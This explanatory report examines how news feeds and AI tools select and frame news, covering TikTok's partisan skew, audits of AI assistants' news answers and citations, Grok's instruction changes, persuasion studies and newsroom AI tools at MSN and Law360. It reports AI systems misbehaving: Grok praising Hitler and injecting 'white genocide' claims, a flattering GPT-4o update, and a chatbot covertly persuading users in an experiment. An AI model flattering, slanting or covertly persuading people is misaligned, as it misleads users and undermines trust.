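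The researchers then had three language models vote on whether each video's transcript was for or against either party, or neutral. For a Republican account, both pro-Republican and anti-Democratic videos counted as matching its politics. Only about a quarter of the recommended videos had English transcripts. The researchers compared these videos with a large sample of those without and found no significant difference in their partisan mix.

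Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content that matched their politics than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content from the other side, most of it attacks on Democrats. *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, the team's account of the project, reports that anti-Democratic videos reached Democratic accounts 14.2% of the time, while anti-Republican videos reached Republican accounts 5.8% of the time.

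These figures are good evidence of a skew for new accounts of this kind, but they don't show that anyone intended it. The Republican training channels were more often independent creators, while the Democratic ones were more often politicians in office. An account that has watched 400 videos by independent creators may get more political videos than one that has watched 400 by politicians, whichever party the videos support. The researchers matched the channels by followers and likes, but channels matched this way can still differ in style.

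The researchers also built 48 models to test whether Republican videos' popularity, measured by likes, comments, shares and follower counts, could explain the skew. None came close, but the models could not include how long real users watched each video, because TikTok doesn't publish it. The team says it can't tell whether the skew came from deliberate design, from the system's response to what people post and watch, or from both.

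The Republican tilt on American TikTok predates the joint venture, so finding it there now would not by itself implicate Ellison or the other new owners. A researcher would also have to show that the tilt had grown since they took over.

### Repeating the audit

A new audit with the same procedure could test this, using the 2024 results as a baseline. Because the team started new accounts every week, its data also show how much the skew normally varied, so a later auditor could check whether a difference of, say, five points is unusual. *Exposure to news and political content on TikTok* (Ge, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) provides a second possible baseline from the same election, with about 200 accounts. It examines how much news and politics the feed shows to people with different interests, so repeating it would be a good way to test the complaint that politics had disappeared from For You.

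Several things would spoil the comparison:

- The training material ages. Two Republican channels vanished during the 2024 audit. Replaying the surviving videos would train an account on an old campaign, but choosing new ones changes the training. It is probably best to keep the rule for choosing channels and apply it again.
- The supply of political videos has changed. In 2024 a Democrat was president, and now Trump is. Creators may simply make more attacks on whoever is in power, so a fair comparison needs a sample of what they posted as well as what the feed recommended.
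- TikTok may respond differently to the accounts. If it now gives less weight to watching and more to likes, accounts that only watch will learn less partisan feeds, and the skew will shrink even if real users see no difference.
- TikTok may catch more of the accounts. It stepped up its detection of bots after November 11, 2024, which ended the original audit.
- The labeling models have changed. The auditor would need to relabel some of the 2024 videos with the new models.

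Even if an auditor repeated the first audit exactly, more than a year would separate the end of that audit from the takeover, and ByteDance could have changed the algorithm in that time. To study later changes, an auditor could train identical accounts in New York and Toronto and run them continuously, using the Toronto accounts as a control group. If the joint venture retrained its model and the skew changed only in New York, retraining would be the likely cause. But nobody can now collect Canadian data from January 2026 to use as a control for the takeover itself.

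### Has the venture retrained it?

The joint venture promised in January to retrain the algorithm on American data. On March 6 its general counsel wrote to the White House that it was "retraining, testing, and updating" the algorithm. In late May Markey complained that the company had disclosed neither a timeline nor a status report. He asked which models it would retrain, on what data and by when, and requested answers by June 18. The venture does not appear to have published any answers.

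The summary of a July opinion by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, states that the venture "has revised" the algorithm. But the opinion, *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), relies on the March letter, which describes work in progress. Retraining has therefore probably begun, but it is unclear how much of the system it covers or whether users already see the result. No published study seems to have compared the feed before and after.

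Retraining could change the feed considerably even if nobody has a political motive. Suppose the old model learned from users worldwide, 10% of whom were American. Suppose also that Americans finish 60% of videos about local crime, while everyone else finishes 30%. A simple model that ignores nationality would predict a 33% completion rate. Trained on Americans alone, it would predict 60%, and the American feed would show more crime videos. A real recommender personalizes its predictions, so the increase would be smaller. The venture has decided to retrain, but a rise in crime videos would still be value drift until someone with authority over the feed reviewed and accepted it.

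Reading the source code would not reveal such a change, because it comes from the data. Reviewing the code would also be slow. Markey cites a Justice Department official who said TikTok has an estimated two billion lines of code, which Oracle thought would take three years to review. The official also doubted that a review could show whether the platform would use its features for benign purposes.

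The joint venture could measure the effect much more directly. If it kept the model it received in January 2026, it could run that model and the retrained one on the same American users and the same pool of videos, then publish the share of news, crime and each party's content in each model's selections.

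## AI assistants that answer questions about the news

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Perplexity condenses the news it selects into one written answer, whereas a TikTok feed gives researchers a list of videos to count. The user rarely learns what the assistant left out. In 2025, 7% of people in the Reuters Institute's survey got news from an AI assistant each week. By 2026, the use of chatbots for news had reached 10%, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

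### The gates in an answer

An assistant with web access typically turns the question into search queries, retrieves some pages, writes an answer, and links to a few of the pages. Material can drop out at any of these four steps.

| Gate | What gets through | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | The pages the assistant finds | The search provider, the model maker, and publishers that block or license their content |
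| Citation | The outlets it names and links to | Mainly the model maker |
| Summary | The facts that survive | The model maker, through training and instructions |
| Framing | The wording and balance on disputed matters | The model maker and, through the question, the user |

The EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes failures in how assistants chose and represented sources. When the BBC asked about bird flu, Copilot said a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a 2006 article. ChatGPT supported a claim about the Pope with a link to the Wikipedia page on Yle, the Finnish broadcaster. Gemini wrote that American tariffs applied to "fentanyl-related items," although the White House page it cited presented them as a punishment over fentanyl trafficking. Gemini also used a satirical radio segment as evidence when asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute.

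The answer alone doesn't always show whether an error came from retrieval or from writing. Weeks after Pope Francis died, three of the assistants still named him as the current Pope. Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer, so retrieval had worked and the error arose in the writing. Gemini's answer included no links, so its search may have failed or it may never have searched.

Publishers partly control which sources an assistant can use, because they can block AI companies' crawlers or sell those companies access. Many of the broadcasters in the study normally block the assistants but lifted the blocks for the test, so the results describe assistants with better access to public broadcasting than they usually have. If the BBC blocks an assistant, other outlets will replace it in the assistant's answers, even though the model and its instructions haven't changed.

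### Two rounds of grading by journalists

The BBC ran the first round alone, using answers it collected from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in December 2024. For the second, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the same four assistants 30 common questions in 14 languages between May 24 and June 10, 2025. The questions were based on what audiences search for, such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" Each prompt also included a request to use the broadcaster's sources where possible. The broadcasters' journalists then graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

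They looked for five kinds of problem: inaccuracy, claims that the cited source didn't support, opinion presented as fact, opinions wrongly attributed to the broadcaster, and missing context. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common (31% of answers), followed by inaccuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). Between 6% and 7% of answers significantly confused opinion with fact. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of sourcing, while the other three assistants had them in 30% to 37%. Without Gemini, the overall figure would have been about 34%.

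This 45% covers many more countries and languages than the first round's 51%, so the EBU and BBC instead compared the BBC's own answers from both rounds.

| Answers with a significant problem | First round (362 answers) | Second round (237 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 51% | 37% |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% |
| Context | 22% | 13% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 12% | 3% |

If the answers were independent, chance would typically produce a difference of about 4 percentage points, so the overall fall of 14 points is probably real. The six-point fall in inaccuracy is weaker evidence. However, the answers weren't fully independent, because all four assistants received the same questions and the second round's 237 answers came from only about 60 questions.

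Even a real fall doesn't prove that the assistants improved. The broadcasters had to choose questions further in advance for the second round, so fewer were about fast-moving stories, which assistants handle badly. However, the first round used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, while the second used free ones, which might have hidden some improvement. The comparison supports a cautious claim that the BBC got better answers in the second round, but it doesn't show that changes in the models were the reason.

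The grading is also better at catching errors than at catching value drift. Like the BBC's grading of individual recommendations, it would miss a gradual change in the mix of subjects.

Changes in how often an assistant refuses to answer can also distort its error rate. The assistants refused 0.5% of questions in the second round, down from 3% in the first. Suppose an assistant declines the 30 hardest of 100 questions and gets 7 of the other 70 wrong. If an update makes it answer all 100, and it gets half of the hard ones wrong, its errors rise from 7 to 22 even though its answers to the other 70 are no worse. A monitor should therefore count refusals separately.

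The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no third round appears to have followed. In July 2026 it was still citing the 45% figure, which is based on models from mid-2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer models have since replaced them.

*AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) describes an August 2026 test in which the American broadcaster NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard used queries based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, but the AI summaries above search results did worse. A company's chatbot and its search summaries can evidently differ enough to need separate tests.

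### Which outlets the assistants cite

*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analyzed 366,087 citations from 12 models that people used on a public comparison site between March and May 2025. About 9% of the citations went to news outlets. The table gives shares of those news citations.

| | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most cited site | Reuters, 22.8% | indiatimes.com, 4.3% | BBC, 3.2% |
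| Top 20 sites together | 67.3% | 31.9% | 28.5% |
| Left-leaning sites | 14.5% | 26.3% | 23.6% |
| Right-leaning sites | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |

Yang calls this a pronounced liberal bias. The sites' political scores are based on whether registered Democrats or Republicans shared their links on Twitter, and at least 72% of each company's news citations went to sites in the center. The study also had no data on the candidate pool, meaning the relevant pages the assistants could retrieve. If right-leaning sites supplied 1% of that pool, a 1% share of the citations would be proportionate. If they supplied 10%, the selection ratio would be 0.1. The figures are good evidence of what users saw, but they don't show which gate produced it.

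When users compared two answers that both cited news, neither the political leaning nor the quality of the sources had a detectable effect on which answer they preferred, though they favored longer answers. A company that monitored only user satisfaction would probably miss a change in the sources its assistant cited.

*Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher and Carley, 2026) compared AI assistants' citations of news outlets with the outlets' web traffic in up to 77 countries. It measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each outlet's percentage share. Four outlets with 25% each give 2,500, while one with 70% and three with 10% each give 5,200. In the median country, citations were between 1.23 times (Grok) and 2.08 times (Gemini) as concentrated as traffic.

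Part of this is unavoidable, since an answer has room for only a few links. But the assistants' choices of outlets were also more alike than the outlets' popularity would predict. The median correlation between two assistants' rankings was 0.65, and shared popularity would account for only about 0.26. This seems to conflict with Yang's finding that the companies cite quite different news sites, but Yang's measure gives most weight to the biggest shares, such as OpenAI's heavy use of Reuters, whereas a rank correlation counts every outlet's position.

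The language of the question also affected which sources the assistants cited. On the comparison site, Russian prompts produced 5.3 times as many citations of Russian state media as English prompts did, and Mandarin prompts produced 2.5 times as many citations of Chinese state media. Most of the evidence for this effect comes from those two countries. The effect may partly reflect which pages exist in each language, but an audit that used only English prompts would miss it.

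The index has the same weakness for detecting drift as the Dutch divergence score. It wouldn't change if Reuters and a state news agency swapped shares, so a monitor also needs the list of outlets.

### Whether licensing deals matter

Yang did not test whether licenses affect which sources a model cites, but the sites OpenAI's models cited most suggest that they might. By then OpenAI had announced agreements with the publishers of all of the top ten news sites: Reuters, the AP, the *Financial Times*, *Axios*, *Time*, *El País*, the Spanish sports paper *AS*, *The Atlantic*, TechRadar and *Le Monde*. Together these sites received 61% of the models' news citations. Only Reuters, the AP and TechRadar were also among the top 20 for Google or Perplexity.

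Perplexity's list shows the opposite pattern. The company had signed agreements with *Time*, *Fortune* and *Der Spiegel*, but none of them made its top 20. The BBC ranked first, and in June 2025 it threatened Perplexity with legal action for using its content without permission.

Licenses therefore seem to affect OpenAI's citations, though perhaps indirectly. Publishers with deals let OpenAI's crawler in, while others, such as *The New York Times*, which sued the company in 2023, have blocked it. The partners could then be cited more often because their rivals are missing. A better test would compare the change in an outlet's share of citations after its deal with the change at similar outlets that signed no deal. *The Washington Post* announced its agreement with OpenAI in April 2025, in the middle of the period Yang studied, so the existing data might allow a small version of it.

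### Building a probe set

An organization can check whether an assistant has changed by running a probe set on it regularly. The set should include both live questions and a fixed packet of articles. Live questions, such as "What happened in the city's courts this week?", test the assistant as people use it, but the right answers change with the news. For the packet, the organization saves articles about one trial and has the model summarize them every month. Because the articles stay the same, a lasting change in the summaries must come from the model, its instructions or the software around them.

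Each packet needs several runs because the same model gives different answers to the same prompt. Suppose a model mentions the defense's case in 60% of its summaries of a trial. One summary from March and one from September will disagree on this point 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4) even if the model hasn't changed. With 100 such packets, each run once a month, the rates for the two months will typically differ by about 7 percentage points by chance. Running each packet ten times a month reduces this to about 2 points. The thousand summaries still cover only 100 trials, so they are reliable evidence of how the model treats those trials but weaker evidence of how it treats court reporting in general.

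The organization should start each run in a new conversation, as the broadcasters did, so that earlier questions don't affect the answer. It should also save the full answer and its links, with the date, language, location, subscription type, model version and any published instructions. The EBU and BBC could not name the models behind the free versions of Copilot and Perplexity. Anthropic publishes the instructions for its Claude app, and *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) cites the version for Claude Opus 5 and gives the date of access.

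Recording a model's name may not be enough either. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o in both rounds of the broadcasters' research. Between the two rounds, in April 2025, OpenAI released an update under the same name that made the model excessively flattering, then withdrew it within days. Somebody who recorded only "GPT-4o" would be unable to explain a strange set of answers from that week.

People should then code a sample of the answers. The EBU and BBC's companion toolkit lists the kinds of error that journalists found, including an overconfident tone, and could be a starting point for the coding form. An organization interested in values would need to add its own questions, such as whether a summary gives the defense's case. Coders should receive the March and September summaries mixed together and without dates. Otherwise a coder who has become stricter over the summer will record a decline even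 if the summaries haven't changed.

Human coding is slow, so many organizations will want a language model to do most of it. An update to this judge can look like a change in the assistant, as with software that labels news topics, so the organization should have the September version of the judge rate the March answers again. The human-coded sample is still necessary, because a judge that made the same errors both times would pass this check.

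### Slant from one version to the next

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's models the same questions. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of the questions in an opinion survey in March but only 22.1% in June. It had largely stopped giving opinions within three months, which would be a major editorial change for a news assistant.

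Another of their tests shows how a probe set can mislead. They first asked the models whether numbers were prime, but used only prime numbers. GPT-4's accuracy collapsed, which many readers took as proof that it had become less capable. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the model had mostly switched from answering "prime" to "not prime," whatever the number. A political probe set needs balanced questions for the same reason. If every question invites agreement with a left-wing claim, a model that becomes more agreeable will appear to move left.

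Liu, Panwang and Gu (2025), in *"Turning Right"?*, repeatedly gave a political questionnaire to successive versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The answers stayed on the libertarian left but moved significantly to the right over time. Researchers dispute whether such questionnaires measure anything stable. Röttger and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found that models' answers changed when they could respond freely instead of picking an option, and when the wording changed slightly. The GPT models' questionnaire answers may therefore have shifted without a similar shift in their answers about the news.

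*PoliticsBench* (2026) uses role-play conversations to score models from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven of its eight models scored between 19 and 39. The eighth, Grok, averaged −7.8, which was not significantly different from zero because its scores varied widely across the 20 scenarios. The benchmark compares different companies' models, but its figures also show how hard it would be to detect drift in one of them. If two versions of a model varied as much as Grok and each faced a different set of 20 scenarios, their average scores would typically differ by 10 points by chance. With Claude's smaller variation, the difference would be about 4 points.

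### Grok's instructions

In 2025, changes to Grok's instructions altered its answers within hours. On May 14, the version that replies to users on X began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa under posts about unrelated subjects, including baseball. Its maker, xAI, said someone had changed the instructions without authorization. The company reversed the change and began publishing the instructions.

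In early July, xAI added a line to Grok's published instructions telling it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. On July 8, Grok praised Hitler in a series of posts, and xAI deleted the line. Four days later, the company gave another explanation, saying that a software update had restored a set of old instructions for about 16 hours, including some that told Grok to match the tone of the posts it was answering.

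Because xAI published Grok's instructions, outsiders could read the new line, see when the company added and removed it, and test its effect. But anyone relying on the published instructions would probably have blamed the "politically incorrect" line alone, because the file did not show that the old instructions were also active. That month, users also discovered that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions about Israel and the Palestinians, although nothing in the published instructions called for this. xAI said that when users asked what Grok thought, the model looked for what the company or Musk had said.

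*The New York Times* used the published instructions for a more systematic test in *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* (2025). It asked Grok 41 political questions under successive versions of the instructions. By July 11, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy, and about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues. An average over all 41 would have hidden much of this change.

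The May episode was an incident rather than value drift, because xAI reversed it quickly. Grok's shift to the right was largely deliberate policy, since Musk had publicly complained about its answers and promised to fix them. The simultaneous move to the left on social issues is a better candidate for drift, if it lasted, because it went against what he had asked for.

### Published principles as a baseline

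An outsider could also measure an assistant against its maker's standard. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, Claude should give balanced information on genuinely contested questions, use neutral rather than loaded terms, and generally not volunteer opinions on heated political issues. But it should also avoid false balance when the evidence is clear.

Two coders could apply some of this, for example by counting loaded terms or checking whether an answer about abortion gives both sides' main arguments. They would have more trouble judging what is "genuinely contested," because people who disagree about a question often also disagree about whether it is open. The principle of balance also does not specify how many outlets an answer should cite, or whether a summary of the week's news should include the courts.

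OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's description of how its models should behave, became less specific in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organizes the guidance around five values, including honesty and transparency, and removes much of the detail on style. OpenAI argues that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The change may well produce better answers, but it gives auditors fewer rules to check.

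These documents are therefore too general to serve as a baseline on their own, but an auditor can combine them with measurements. If loaded terms appear in 4% of answers in March and 9% in September, the rise is a failure by Anthropic's own standard, because its constitution states a preference for neutral wording. The constitution gives no numerical baseline, so the auditor can use the March rate. The auditor should also keep a dated copy of the document, because its maker can revise it between the two tests.

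### How much a hidden slant matters

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI trying to persuade people in text conversations was more persuasive than professional canvassers and championship debaters. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that between 36% and 42% of the opinion change from conversations with GPT-4o remained a month later.

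A slanted news answer differs from a debate because the user hasn't agreed to one. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a closer case with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

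*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models persuaded people when researchers told them to argue a side, but had no detectable effect without such instructions. This is reassuring about accidental drift, which would usually be less persuasive than deliberate argument. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues more broadly that the large persuasive effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world.

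The eight-week experiment is a limited guide to news assistants, though. It concerned a single policy, which the chatbot addressed only when it came up, whereas a news assistant with a slant could apply it to every story a user asks about. The experiment also measured how arguments affected opinions. If an assistant stopped mentioning court cases, its users might keep the same view of the courts but would know less about them.

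Changes in source selection can also harm publishers without persuading any readers. Carragher and Carley estimate that if all search traffic to American news sites passed through Google's AI summaries and followed their citations, the concentration of that traffic among owners would rise by 33%. The merger of Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery, which put CBS News and CNN under one owner in October 2026, raises the same measure of concentration by 10%. The 33% estimate assumes that readers follow the citations, which nobody has yet shown. Carragher and Carley cite a recent estimate that people click only about one in twenty AI citations, so even the outlets an assistant cites most often may receive few visitors from it.

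## AI tools inside newsrooms: story selection, bias checks and headlines

A newsroom that uses a generative model for its own work can check it more closely than an outsider can check ChatGPT. The newsroom has every input, every suggestion and the published result, and it can stop using the model. These advantages help little if nobody keeps the records or has the authority to act on them. At Microsoft's news site MSN, software took over much of the story selection. At the legal news service Law360, people still choose and write the stories, but software checks their wording. In both cases, the complaints came from people who did not control the software.

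### MSN after the editors left

MSN.com is the default start page on devices that run Microsoft software. It republishes articles from news organizations in exchange for a share of the advertising revenue. In 2018 more than 800 editors helped select the articles, according to *How Microsoft is making a mess of the news after replacing staff*, a 2023 CNN investigation by O'Sullivan and Gordon. In 2020 Microsoft began moving to a feed that an algorithm tailors to each reader, and laid off dozens of contract editors. The automated systems also rewrote headlines and replaced images, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft says it wants to use AI responsibly*. Microsoft declined to explain the new selection method to The Batch, the newsletter that published *Algorithms Choose the News*, so outsiders had to judge the method by what appeared on the page.

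| When | What MSN published | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2020 | A story about the singer Jade Thirlwall with a photo of her bandmate Leigh-Anne Pinnock | Choice of image |
| August 2023 | A false report that President Biden fell asleep during a moment of silence for wildfire victims | Choice of story |
| September 2023 | An obituary of a basketball player headlined "Brandon Hunter useless at 42" | Choice of story |
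| October 2023 | A false report that a San Francisco official had resigned | Choice of story |
| Late 2023 | A poll asking readers whether a woman in a *Guardian* article had died by murder, accident or suicide | AI-generated addition |

The photo (described in People Matters' *Another failed attempt of AI replacing humans*) and the poll were serious single failures, but they don't show which stories the software favored. Each of the three bad stories was also a single failure, and three in three months could be bad luck on a site that republishes so much.

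The better evidence of a lasting shift is the change in which sources MSN featured. Ryn Pfeuffer, a contractor who had chosen lifestyle stories for MSN until Microsoft laid off her whole team in May 2020, told CNN that the homepage had become unrecognizable. She said it prominently featured hyperpartisan articles from small sites that revealed little about who ran them, and that her team would never have used those sites. CNN also saw such articles on the page. If Microsoft chose a personalized feed but nobody there decided to promote fringe publishers, the change was value drift.

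Nobody has published a count to support it, though. Pfeuffer was comparing the page with her memory of it, and she had lost her job to the change. Techdirt's *Microsoft’s Use Of ‘AI’ In Journalism Has Been An Irresponsible Mess* says that MSN had already been moving towards clickbait for years. Microsoft blamed "low quality articles contributed to the feed," which would make the supply of articles part of the problem. To separate the explanations, Microsoft could compare each publisher's selection ratio before and after 2020. Outsiders can't do this from saved copies of the homepage, because each reader now sees a different homepage.

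The *Guardian*'s publisher had asked Microsoft beforehand not to apply experimental AI to its journalism. After the poll, the publisher's chief executive, Anna Bateson, wrote to Microsoft's president to demand that the company take full responsibility. Microsoft easily corrected the poll problem by disabling polls on all news articles. On its choice of sources, which mattered more, it said only that it was working with its partners on the low-quality material. It would not say how many human editors still worked on the site, if any.

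### A bias check on every story

In late 2024, the data company LexisNexis built a set of AI tools for the newsroom of Law360, which it owns. One rates the "bias" of a draft and picks out lines that should sound more impartial. It runs on an OpenAI model, according to Media Bias/Fact Check's *Media News Daily* (2025). Andrew Deck of Nieman Lab reported how the tool became compulsory, and Practice Source's *Law360 mandates reporters use AI “bias” detection on all stories* reproduces the article.

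At a staff meeting in April 2025, Teresa Harmon, the LexisNexis vice president in charge of legal news, accused the newsroom of liberal bias in its coverage of the Trump administration. She cited unspecified reader complaints and the headline "DOGE officials arrive at SEC with unclear agenda," and suggested that the bias tool might help. On May 15 the editor-in-chief, Anne Urda, told the union that AI tools, including those for neutral wording, headlines and tags, were now mandatory for all stories. She told several employees that the decision came from "above her," but Deck could not establish whether Harmon had a direct role.

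Deck reviewed nearly a dozen examples of the tool's suggestions, including these.

| Subject of the story | What the tool flagged | Its objection or suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Court ruling against sending the National Guard to Los Angeles | A statement that no president had done this without a governor's request in 60 years | It "might subtly critique the administration" |
| The same ruling | The judge "pushed back" | Use a milder word, such as "disagreed" |
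| Supreme Court ruling on workplace discrimination | Experts' view that it came at a key time for employment law | It "may suggest a perspective" |
| Discrimination suit by an anesthesiologist | A line saying the suit spotlighted ableism and sexism in health care | Leave out the broader implications |

The objection to "pushed back" is arguable, although the judge had called the deployment the act of a monarchist. The first objection is harder to defend because it treats a historical fact as an opinion. Acting on the last would remove the kind of analysis that lawyers presumably pay Law360 for.

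The union represents more than 200 of the newsroom's 350 people. Over 90% of its members signed a petition on June 17 asking management to make the tool "completely voluntary." They argued that it was unproven and that journalists should choose their own tools. NYC CLC's *Take Action*, a labor council's appeal on their behalf, adds that the tool often flagged quotations from sources and court filings as biased, and that it would slow the work down. Staff also told Deck that nobody had made clear who in the editing process had to run the check.

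Management gave the staff little explanation. Urda wrote that leadership was "exploring how to increase usage" of the tools. She also told union members that management could monitor each employee's use and discipline those who refused. Published accounts do not appear to settle whether Law360 later dropped the requirement.

### How defensible edits add up

In Deck's examples, the tool nearly always pushed towards milder language. Reporters rejected most of its suggestions, but the ones they accept could still add up. A human copy editor softens some sentences and sharpens others, so many of the changes cancel out over a year. Changes that nearly all soften the language don't. "Disagreed" is a good word for what one judge did, but if every judge "disagrees," readers can no longer tell an ordinary ruling from a furious one.

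Suppose a publication runs 200 stories a day, each with four sentences that use a strong verb or point out that something is unusual, for a total of 800. The tool flags half of them and reporters accept a fifth of the flags, which removes 80 sentences and leaves 720, a loss of 10%. After some months, reporters tire of the flags and stop writing a quarter of these sentences, so the drafts contain only 600. The tool flags 300, reporters accept 60, and readers see 540. The publication has now lost about a third of these sentences, but a manager who looked only at accepted edits would see them fall from 80 a day to 60 and think the tool's influence was fading.

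The reporters Breed studied learned their papers' policy in a similar way, from what editors cut, but a tool can give the same hint on every story on the same day. Law360's management decided that copy should sound neutral, so a milder tone is policy. If stories also stop mentioning when a government action is unusual, that omission is drift unless someone in charge has approved it.

To detect this drift, an editor needs stories published before the tool arrived. The editor could count strong verbs and statements of precedent in, say, 200 reports on court rulings from early 2025 and 200 from a year later. The rulings themselves may have become milder or fiercer, so the editor should run the same count on a rival legal news service that doesn't use the tool.

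### Which stories models choose

A bias checker reviews stories that people have already chosen. Researchers have also had generative models choose stories, and found preferences that no editor had requested.

Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, tested twelve models on 3,855 news events. For each event, a model picked one of three articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. The researchers ran the test with the outlets' names hidden, shown, and swapped between articles. Swapping the names noticeably changed which articles the models picked, so they were not judging the text alone. Most of the larger models favored left-leaning and centrist outlets, and were more likely to pick an article with a right-leaning perspective when it carried one of those outlets' names. Smaller models had weaker preferences.

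Telling the models not to favor any source did little, and sometimes strengthened the preference. Asking them which outlets they preferred was also unreliable, since their stated rankings often differed from their actual choices. A newsroom could instead remove the outlets' names before the model sorts the stories. But the model then couldn't take into account an outlet's record, which is a legitimate reason to trust its report. Khan and colleagues don't argue that every such preference is bad.

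Two models in the test shared the same base model but had different further training, and their preferences differed markedly. A supplier that retrains a model could therefore change which outlets a newsroom's tool favors without touching the newsroom's instructions. The twelve models tested were mostly small ones from 2024 and early 2025, so a newsroom would have to repeat the test on the model it uses.

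The name swap would also work as a test of a bias checker. An editor could take 100 sentences criticizing invented governors, label the governors as members of one party and then the other, and see whether the tool flags both versions equally often.

*Exploring the News Judgment of Large Language Models* (Long, McCray and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models in the role of assignment editor at a city newspaper. In each trial, a model saw 20 fictional missing-person cases and chose a few for in-depth reporting. Nearly all the models favored people described as Black, whereas American news media have a long record of favoring missing white women. GPT-4o chose people described as Black about twice as often as people described as white. The difference mostly disappeared when only a name suggested the person's race, but it returned when the case gave both a name and a race.

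Long and colleagues suspect that developers overcorrected when trying to prevent bias, but could not test this. The tool's selection depends on how the police write their notices, which is a practical problem for a newspaper. If one department states race and its neighbor doesn't, the tool could treat two similar cases differently.

The models also differed in which cases they selected as newsworthy. Missing children made up about 75% of the cases chosen by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 25% of those chosen by OpenAI's o3-mini. A newspaper with room for four cases would go from three children to one if it switched from Claude to o3-mini, even with the same instructions and the same cases. The researchers tried many versions of the instructions and got nearly identical results, so rewording the instructions might not undo such a change. They did not give the same cases to human editors,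 so nobody knows which model's choices were closer to those of a real newsroom.

### How far models agree with editors

In *Public Service Algorithm*, a study for the European Broadcasting Union, Mel and Noir (2025) compared how editors and AI models rate articles. Twenty-seven editors from public broadcasters and eight models separately rated the same 30 articles on four criteria: in-depth analysis, diversity, relevance across borders, and a forward-looking approach. The two best models, Qwen 72B and Mistral Nemo, each put four of the editors' top five articles in their own top five. (Mel and Noir give this as 75%, but four out of five is 80%.) Three models matched only two of the editors' top five. Picking five articles at random would match 0.8 on average, so even the weakest models did better than chance.

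Six of the eight models also ranked the same article in their top five, although the editors had not. A newsroom probably could not remove such a preference by combining votes from several models, because the models share it.

The editors' top five came from averages over many people, and individuals differed widely. One editor gave diversity an average score of 0.18 and another gave it 3.2. A model that matches the average may therefore agree with the group more closely than some of its members do. This counts in the model's favor, but a broadcaster that replaced several editors with one model would lose their disagreements. The union plans to have models automatically rate stories in an exchange that receives about 2,000 a day.

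Agreement was weaker when models judged leads for a specialist reporter. In *LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams*, Hagar, Silver and colleagues (2025) had five OpenAI models read articles about AI in journalism, extract possible stories and rate each one's newsworthiness from 1 to 5. The best model found 72 of the 75 leads that three of the researchers had identified.

The models' ratings were within one point of the researchers' average 72% to 92% of the time, but this is a weak test on a five-point scale, because a program that rated everything 3 would be within one point of every score from 2 to 4. All five models had larger squared errors than if they had given every lead the researchers' overall average. Their ratings rose somewhat with the researchers' but were mostly too high. The three researchers also agreed poorly with one another, which limits how well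 any model could do.

In a one-week trial, o3 extracted 274 leads, and a reporter on the team rated 20 of them. The average scores were close, 3.27 from the model and 3.47 from the reporter, but their individual scores were within a point of each other on fewer than half of the leads. Monitoring only the average would have missed most of this disagreement. The model overrated vague leads about novel technology and underrated ones with concrete effects in newsrooms. It also found three strong leads that the reporter hadn't known about, for about 15 cents a day. That seems worth the cost if the reporter still checks the low-rated leads occasionally.

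### Headlines

Models also write headlines in recognizable ways. *GATTINA*, one of the tests in *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (2025), uses about 30,000 Italian articles with their published headlines. Two professional journalists read a small sample of the models' headlines and found that they often broke length limits, included more details than an editor would, and made definite statements where more cautious wording was possible. They also tended to put a key phrase before a colon. Counting colons would be an easy way to estimate how much of a newspaper's headline writing has passed to a model. The definite wording matters more because it can change what is reported, as when "Minister may resign" becomes "Minister to resign".

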